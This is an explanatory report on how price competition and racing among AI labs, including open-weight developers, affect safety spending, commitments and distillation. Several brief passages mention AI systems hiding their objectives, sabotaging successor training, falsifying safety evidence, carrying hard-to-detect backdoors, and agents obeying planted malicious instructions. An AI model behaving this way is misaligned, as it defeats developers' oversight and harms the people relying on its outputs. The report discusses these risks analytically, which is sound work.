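*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how rivalry affects the speed of AI development, using a model with three labs. The labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

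Gan took the figures for racing labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would race at the scenario's speed. Only the results for the common rule and for other changes to the race are predictions of the model.

In Gan's model, three labs race for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would hurt all three. Each also wants to finish first, because a one-year lead multiplies its odds of winning a commercial prize against a given rival by 2.5. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as the common rule would require. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to the contest for the prize, or about 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

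| Change to the race | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Lead counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

*Figures from Gan.*

Lower prices slow this race only if they reduce the prize for winning relative to the value of the business that every surviving lab keeps, whether or not it wins. If both fall by the same proportion, the labs go just as fast. If the prize falls by two thirds and the value of the business stays the same, research drops to about 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe drops to 49%.

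Labs in the model can't choose their safety spending, which Gan fixes at 5% of computing power. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Labs respond to the requirement by shifting computing power from serving customers to capability research, which rises from 50% to 75%. Without that shift, the chance of catastrophe would fall further. A rule that only requires more safety spending can therefore achieve less than regulators expect. Serving customers earns labs nothing in the model, so it can't be used to predict how cheaper tokens would affect a lab's safety budget.

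One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab adopts the slowest pace, its rivals reduce research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

### Crowded races and smaller budgets

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and the danger rises.

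If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses a related argument to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment despite acknowledging the danger.

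In the illustration with the shrinking prize, suppose an accident costs every lab 25, no matter which lab causes it. Two labs competing for a prize of 100 then spend 0.714 of their budgets on safety, compared with 0.733 when only the winner suffers. Each lab takes slightly less care, even though an accident is now worse for the labs as a group, because losing the race no longer protects a lab from the damage.

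Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model how smaller budgets could affect risk. In their model, firms with fewer resources reach AGI later on average. In a market with few firms, firms spend part of any extra resources on safety, which can reduce the danger. Once the market is crowded enough for firms to race at an expected loss, extra resources make the race more dangerous. If price pressure from open-weight models lowers revenue, it could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms and reduce it in a crowded one.

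### How people behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people make such choices. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. A race lasted nine rounds on average, but the players did not know when it would end.

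The player who got further won 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked losing everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it did not. They later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%.

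The lack of a difference is surprising, because two players who always chose unsafe development could expect about 27 points each when the maximum risk was 60%, but only 7 when it was 90%. Two who always played safe would get about 59 each. One possible explanation is that a single unsafe choice carried little risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, one unsafe choice was enough to win, and its risk was only 10% even when the maximum was 90%.

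Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. For participants who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were 83–90% higher if their opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is weaker, despite the paper's title. After rounds where both players chose safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 in the other). After rounds where the participant played unsafe and the opponent played safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

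These findings are exploratory and correlational. The experiment varied the risk but not the number of competitors or the size of the prize, so it did not test whether competition itself makes people less careful. The participants were members of the public, and their accidents in the game hurt nobody else. Still, the experiment suggests that a lab's view of what its rivals are doing could matter as much as its own appetite for risk.

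### Why the models disagree

The largest disagreement is over whether competition raises or lowers safety spending, and the answer depends on who pays for an accident. In Tsoy's model, companies pay for their own accidents and sell more when they have fewer. In the race models, whoever finishes first gets the reward, and being careful doesn't attract customers. As with software security, a lab could therefore take more care to prevent failures its customers notice and less to prevent harm to outsiders.

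The predicted effect of lower prices on safety depends on what else falls with them. Labs take more care if the prize shrinks while the loss from an accident stays the same. They don't change their behaviour if both shrink together, and they may spend less if investors respond to lower prices by cutting budgets. In Tsoy's model, lower fees don't reduce safety investment because each improvement still earns the provider the same amount. The model assumes that the provider can always pay for these improvements.

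The models that predict harm from extra labs differ in what they assume a new lab brings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan gives every new lab its own computing power, but the main version of the model assumes that adding labs doesn't change total danger if every lab keeps the same research share. In a second version, each lab adds its own danger. Research shares can then fall as the number of labs grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. An open-weight developer with its own chips and investors fits this second version better.

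Economic models disagree about whether it is safer for competitors to know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes cooperation harder. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact repeatedly, so they can slow down on the understanding that everyone will start racing again if one of them cheats. Secrecy weakens this arrangement because the longer a firm can hide a new AI model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking what labs have developed but not yet released.

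Gan's most favourable result for openness assumes that every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and each fully shares the danger its research adds to, so labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this assumption because they usually come without the training data or methods, and frontier labs keep their own findings private. An open-weight developer can therefore shorten a frontier lab's lead without removing the lab's reason to race for a new one.

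## Have frontier labs spent less on safety under price pressure?

No published figure shows a frontier lab cutting its safety spending because of price competition. Anthropic's research spending has grown so fast that the company is unlikely to have cut its safety spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened written safety commitments since the start of 2025. Both attributed the changes to what rivals might build and how carelessly they might build it, and neither mentioned rivals' prices.

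### What the budgets show

Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to a chart in R&D World. That was about 57% of its total costs for that period and nearly three times its total costs in the first half of 2025.

The figure combines safety research with all other research. But even if every dollar Anthropic spent in early 2025 went to research, spending on safety research could have fallen only if its share of all research spending fell by more than about two thirds. If the share was 10% then, it would have to be below 3.4% now. This calculation leaves out safety costs that accountants may not count as research, such as monitoring customers for misuse.

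Computing budgets have grown in the same way. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year. At that rate, OpenAI could halve the share of its computing power that goes to safety and still spend 50% more on computing for safety than a year earlier.

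A larger amount may not be enough, though. More capable models need more testing and stronger safeguards, and in several of the race models the danger depends on the share spent on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to that amount. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of such systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This all happened before DeepSeek R1 came out, so labs can neglect safety without any pressure from cheap open-weight models.

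Staff numbers are also becoming a worse measure of safety effort. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A small team with a lot of computing power may now get more done than a large one did two years ago. But this cheaper research may not be as good. Anthropic also warned that misaligned models, which behave in ways their developers did not intend, could undermine the work, and that its ability to measure the problem may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives.

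Testing times are too poorly documented to show whether labs have spent less on safety. Budgets may also leave out one of the largest safety costs of 2026, the sales Anthropic gave up by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from most customers in April. Those sales could have exceeded the salaries of everyone who tested the model.

Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to spend less on safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must legally balance profit against the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The founders could still cut safety spending themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices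 for safety, because the company wanted to sound normal to investors.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI introduced a way to relax these requirements. It wrote that it "may adjust" them if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

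OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

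Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The Decoder noted that the new policy came shortly after the reports that OpenAI had cut its testing times. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, to be handled instead through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

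OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention open weights. The clause would cover a company like Moonshot if OpenAI regarded it as a frontier developer, which would be easy to argue when Moonshot's models are only a few months behind. OpenAI could then remove most of its safeguards and still keep its promise to stay more protective than a rival whose users can remove them all. The only real limit would be the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

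OpenAI has since added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, implied that the company would stop developing and releasing more capable models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes how Anthropic widened an exception to this promise. The exception first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to cases where any rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to,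 without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. It now commits to some precautions regardless of what others do, but commits to those it recommends for the whole industry only under certain conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) named the competitors as OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which mainly sell closed models.

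Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the change affects future models. For example, it no longer promises security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think it is better for the company to admit that it wouldn't pause than to retain a promise it would break.

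Three of Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Effect of an equally capable open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The commitment lapses |
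| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary | The commitment lapses unless the rival has contained the risk too |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | The commitment applies as usual |

*The policy does not mention open weights, so the last column is an inference from its wording.*

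In the first two cases, a company counts as a competitor based on its model's ability, regardless of price or licence. A single open-weight developer that caught up could therefore free Anthropic from both commitments to delay. Even a developer four months behind might qualify, since the policy doesn't define "soon". An open-weight developer would also struggle to show that it had contained the risk. Anthropic's standard includes a strong argument that users won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and a developer can't control people who have downloaded its weights.

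Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this statement of intent is much weaker than the promise it replaced.

When Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what other developers did, presumably including open-weight developers with sufficiently capable models.

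### Is it worth guarding what anyone can download?

These clauses all rely on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models. Suppose 100 people a month try to use a closed model for cyberattacks, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. Then an equally capable open-weight model appears, and 80 of those 90 succeed by using it instead. The closed model's safeguards now prevent only 10 attacks a month, but they cost the lab as much as before and still block some honest customers, so the lab has less reason to keep them.

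This reasoning applies only to abilities that someone has already released. If the open-weight model arrives four months after the closed one, the safeguards prevent 360 attacks in the meantime. If it arrives after seven months, the upper end of the UK AI Security Institute's range for computer security, they prevent 630. Software companies can also use that time to fix the flaws a new model can find. Dropping safeguards early could shorten the delay, since a rival could train a model on the closed model's unguarded answers and release its weights.

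The argument also does not apply to some of the dangers Anthropic worries about most. One is that a model used inside the company could sabotage the training of its successors or falsify evidence about their safety. A free model running on someone else's computer does not make that less likely.

Labs can easily misuse the argument as well. Williams and Freund point out that a lab that has promised to pause unless rivals are careless has an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it isn't. Anthropic's current policy makes this harder to do quietly. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve.

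A lab that updates its baseline after every release could approve a long series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. One of Anthropic's thresholds avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline. It covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic suggests comparing the risk from these models with the risk in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so an open-weight release in 2026 can't make the next closed model look harmless by comparison.

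### Stricter safeguards on a cheaper model

Anthropic tightened safeguards during the price war. Nolan reports that Opus 5.5, which cost less than its predecessor, had the level of protection against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and AI development that Anthropic had previously reserved for its more advanced Fable 5.1.

Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 performed as well as Fable 5.1, so the stricter safeguards may have only kept up with the model's abilities. But Anthropic extended its protections to a cheaper model when falling prices were making them relatively more expensive. Safeguards that check every request are an obvious place to save money when prices fall, because they take a larger share of the lab's margin. If a job costs $10 to run and the checks add 50 cents, they take 5% of the $10 margin when the lab charges $20, and more than 8% of the $6 margin when it has to charge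 $16.

It had commercial reasons to do this. A reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards had helped keep that model off the market for 18 days in June. A lab that loses sales when its safeguards fail has a reason to pay for better ones, even if its margins are shrinking. This incentive is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay for damage worth far more than it owns. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

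### How careful are open-weight developers?

U.S. government tests in 2025 found much weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. In September, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were handling. The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, but the gap is too large to dismiss as bias. The results are better evidence about DeepSeek in 2025 than about today's models, which have been through several new versions.

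The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked the Chinese developers well below the frontier labs. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, DeepSeek and Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. xAI also received a D, although its best models are closed, so publishing weights can't be the only reason for a low grade. The index depends partly on what companies disclose, which penalises those that do safety work without writing about it.

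Some open-weight developers give up performance for safety. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data is the clearest example, because the effects of filtering persist after people download the weights. Filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, though users with enough data and computing power can train the missing knowledge back in.

Price pressure may do more harm among the companies that host open-weight models. Prices are close to cost, so a host that pays for strict checks on misuse has to charge more or earn less, and the customers it turns away can go to a host without checks. The companies that shared OpenSSL were in a similar position, except that they suffered when the shared code failed.

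### Did prices play a part?

Price competition doesn't explain the timing of these changes very well. Anthropic widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, three months before R1. It dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, five months before the run of price cuts that began with GPT-5.6 Luna, although it had already cut the price of Opus in November 2025. OpenAI added its clause three months after R1, but before it cut the price of o3.

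Competition in general is a much better explanation, since both companies named other developers' behaviour as the reason. News reports linked Anthropic's change to competitors that were closed labs. Open-weight developers may have added to the pressure by making the whole industry less likely to agree to the same precautions, but neither policy singles them out.

Many experts believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. These are opinions about races in general, and the survey did not cover whether cheap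 models reduce safety budgets.

Price competition could still have affected spending that outsiders can't see. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and a lab under pressure might give a safety team fewer chips than it asked for. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. If labs published such minimums and reported against them every quarter, outsiders could check whether safety spending fell after a price cut.

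## Where does the comparison with software break down?

The history of free software is a fairly good guide to who will earn money from AI, but a weaker guide to how fast and how carefully frontier labs will move. Running a model takes scarce chips, and only a few companies can afford to train a strong one. Some of those companies also seem to learn from the closed models they compete with. For safety, the largest differences appear after a release, because nobody can recall the weights, and the people a dangerous model harms may never have been customers.

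### What has repeated itself

Taboga gives four reasons why commercial software survived free alternatives, and all four now apply to AI. Free and commercial programs suited different customers, vendors sold their programs together with services, demand grew across the industry, and vendors learned to profit from free software.

Many customers use both open and closed models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 50% used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. The delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). Giving easier work to a cheaper model can save a lot of money. One programmer cited by Taboga said coding with AI help costs roughly $10 an hour with a top American model, but under 50 cents with DeepSeek.

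Demand has grown so much that the closed labs sell far more tokens than before, even though their market share has shrunk. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Amazon have all released open-weight models, much as Microsoft came to support Linux on its cloud service. Other American companies build on Chinese weights. The coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. It did not admit that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers found that name in the service's responses, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

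### Every user needs chips

A million more people can copy Linux without making it more expensive for anyone else. But an AI model needs chips for every request, wherever it runs, and chips are scarce. That is why Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers days after launching Kimi K3. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Z.ai had already appealed for help with its own shortage of computing power in February.

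The price of using an open-weight model can therefore rise, even though the weights are free. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla lists as the first such increase by an open-weight developer. Independent hosts can undercut such an increase only if they have spare chips, and their own costs may rise too. The technology blogger Martin Alderson passes on a warning from the investor Gavin Baker that companies which had rented chips for around $2 an hour, on contracts of two or three years, hope to renew at $4 when those contracts end. A host whose server cost had been $0.67 per million tokens would then have to charge at least $1.33, unless better software offset the increase.

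A shortage of chips can also limit how many customers leave a frontier lab for open-weight models at once, whereas free software had no such limit. Suppose 30% of a lab's customers want to switch, but the hosts have chips for only a third of them. The rest have to stay or outbid other customers for capacity. Alderson argues that in the summer of 2026, the companies with spare computing power could set prices, rather than those with the smartest models. Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for 300 megawatts of capacity and still warned its users that capacity might be tight.

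A good free alternative may therefore lower AI prices less, and less permanently, than the history of Linux suggests. A chip shortage raises the closed labs' costs too, so it does not necessarily give them an advantage.

### Few companies can pay for a successor

When Elastic and Redis restricted their licences, other companies took the last open version of each product and kept developing it. Anyone can do the same with open weights, up to a point. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, and about three quarters of the model's training compute went into Cursor's own further training. But a much stronger base model requires another large training run, and only a handful of companies have paid for one and then released the weights.

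Open-weight developers also learn less from their users than Linux did. Linux's users could repair its code, which is why each of them counted for more than a Windows user in Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model. Taboga points out that companies that serve an AI model collect their customers' conversations and corrections as a by-product. If customers run Kimi on their own machines or through an independent host, Moonshot gets none of that data unless they share it. Popularity could therefore help a closed model improve more than it helps an open-weight one.

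With so few developers, a government can slow the supply of new models by restricting developers' access to chips. The United States restricted access on November 19, 2026. Suppliers of American chips to data centres abroad now need a licence if the data centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). According to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then come out around the middle of 2027. The Information reports that Moonshot wants K4 to be significantly larger than K3, so it would need even more chips.

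If the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier today and nobody releases a better one for a year, it will be 16 months behind. Hosts could keep selling it, and customers with simple tasks would lose nothing, but frontier labs would have much less competition for difficult work. Developers may find ways around the shortage. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

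### Will open weights stay open?

In June 2026, Alderson argued in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that developers were becoming less generous. Meta had not released the weights of its Muse Spark models, and Alibaba increasingly offered new models first, or only, on its paid service. Moonshot had added a condition to Kimi K2.6's licence requiring companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. DeepSeek, however, had loosened its terms.

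Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and look for better ones. He worries that if open-weight models disappeared, a few labs could raise prices for everybody.

Meta has since partly reversed course with Muse Spark Open, and Amazon has joined the open-weight developers with Ergo. Alibaba is a better example of a company becoming more closed, but it still gives away some of its Qwen models, which bring customers to its cloud service. The evidence shows companies changing their minds about openness as their interests change, sometimes within months, rather than steadily retreating from it.

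The greater threat to openness could be that open-weight developers catch up with the frontier. A developer far behind gives up little revenue by publishing its weights, since few people would pay much for the model. One that has nearly caught up, as Moonshot had with Kimi K3, could charge frontier prices if it kept the weights to itself. Moonshot has published them so far, but only after 11 or 12 days as the sole seller. A longer delay would let it earn more while still calling its models open.

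### Learning from the competition

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". For example, a company might send 100,000 programming tasks to Claude and train its own model to imitate the answers. Frontier labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American government accepts small-scale or authorised distillation, but treats industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

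In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much higher numbers and names more companies.

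| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

*Minimum numbers of exchanges with Claude, as counted by Anthropic. The February figures came without dates.*

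OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek and, in September, against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. But both accusers compete with these companies, and outsiders can't check their logs. The counts also measure how often a company used Claude, not how much its models improved as a result.

Taboga writes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the American government's claim that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. He wrote sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15 (quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The short interval limits how much Fable could have contributed. But Anthropic had also sold Fable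 briefly in June, and a developer can add another model's answers late in training without starting again. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models.

China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In at least one clear case, the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model and based most of Inkling's design on DeepSeek-V3, according to Asia Times. Other critics see a double standard, since Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books.

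### How far can copying take a model?

Taboga doubts that copied answers are enough for long tasks. The student learns from situations the teacher got into. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training data doesn't cover, and it may not know how to recover. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

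1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. Frontier labs reduce this problem with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts itself, so it also learns to recover from its own errors. Labs can also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most useful material for training a student model to imitate them.

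Amazon's tests fit this argument, since Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.2 at ordinary coding but did far worse on very long tasks. But Kimi may be weak at long tasks for other reasons, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's training data came from Claude.

Distillation can also involve more than copying a teacher model's answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which would let a student model attempt problems itself and learn from its mistakes. In Alibaba's tests with its Qwen3 models, a student that learned from the teacher's judgment of the student's attempts scored 74.4% on a mathematics exam, compared with 55.0% for one that learned from the teacher's finished answers. Alibaba owned both models, though, so the student could learn from internal data that Anthropic does not give its customers. Taboga considers the question open.

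The best evidence that open-weight developers depend on closed models is what happened when access to those models became harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a source told The Business Times. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). These reports rely on anonymous sources, and a single delayed model could have several causes. Still, developers would probably not go to so much trouble if distillation did little for them.

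Linux's programmers copied the design of Unix, but they could improve Linux without waiting for Sun to release a better Unix. Firefox gained users while Microsoft was barely updating its browser. If open-weight developers rely on closed models, a frontier lab that slowed down would slow its pursuers too, so the browser wars may exaggerate how quickly competitors would overtake a cautious lab. But the dependence is only partial. Fudan University points out that DeepSeek's more efficient model designs could not have come from Claude's answers, and Chinese developers could go on making such improvements without access to American models.

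### Some users don't want the fix

People install security updates because a flaw in their browser endangers their own computer. The people most likely to misuse an AI model have a reason to keep the flawed version. Suppose a developer discovers that its open-weight model gives detailed help with cyberattacks and releases a safer version. If 95% of users switch, the remaining 5% may include nearly all the attackers, in which case the new version will prevent very little harm.

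Open-weight developers also have great difficulty monitoring how people use their models, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement. Frequent releases and quick fixes, which worked for browsers, therefore offer much less protection, and nearly all the safety work has to happen before release.

Faults are also harder to find in weights than in code. The engineer who discovered the XZ Utils backdoor could trace slow logins to particular lines of code. Researchers who suspect a backdoor in a model mostly have to test how the model behaves, and they may never try the input that triggers the backdoor. Open weights do help, because researchers can run unlimited tests and study the model's internal activity, which closed labs rarely allow.

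In July 2026, a large group of American technology companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Amodei agreed with much of it but disputed its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and he proposes safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also sees promise in modular training, which aims to keep different kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a model. Anthropic sells closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the debate, although he opposes a ban on open weights.

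### When the victims are not customers

Competition improved software security when careless vendors lost customers, but a company that tries to prevent AI misuse can lose customers for doing so. Suppose a host has 1,000 customers, five of whom use its models for fraud. Strict checks would drive away those five and perhaps 20 honest customers who find the checks annoying. The host would lose 2.5% of its customers and earn nothing from the people it protected from fraud.

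Software had victims of this kind too, such as the people whose data Equifax lost. But a flaw in a program mostly gave attackers a way into computers that ran it, while a capable AI model can help them attack people and organisations that have never used it. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry.

The risks could be worse in biology. Amodei fears that a capable enough model would let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Buyers choosing between AI providers don't account for that risk.

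Distillation adds to the problem because the student model can acquire another model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilling general reasoning can help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology and computer security, even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A frontier lab that spends heavily on safeguards can therefore still contribute to a rival model that has none.

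### AI that helps build better AI

Windows became more valuable as more people used it, but it did not help Microsoft write the next version much faster than its rivals could write theirs. AI models increasingly do help with their own development. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a four-month lead now represents as much progress as an eight-month lead used to.

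The lab's lead could also grow. Suppose a lab and its open-weight rival both improve by one point a month, and the rival is four points, or four months, behind. AI then doubles the lab's pace but not the rival's. A year later, the lab has gained 24 points and the rival 12. The rival is now at the level the lab reached after four months, so it is eight months behind.

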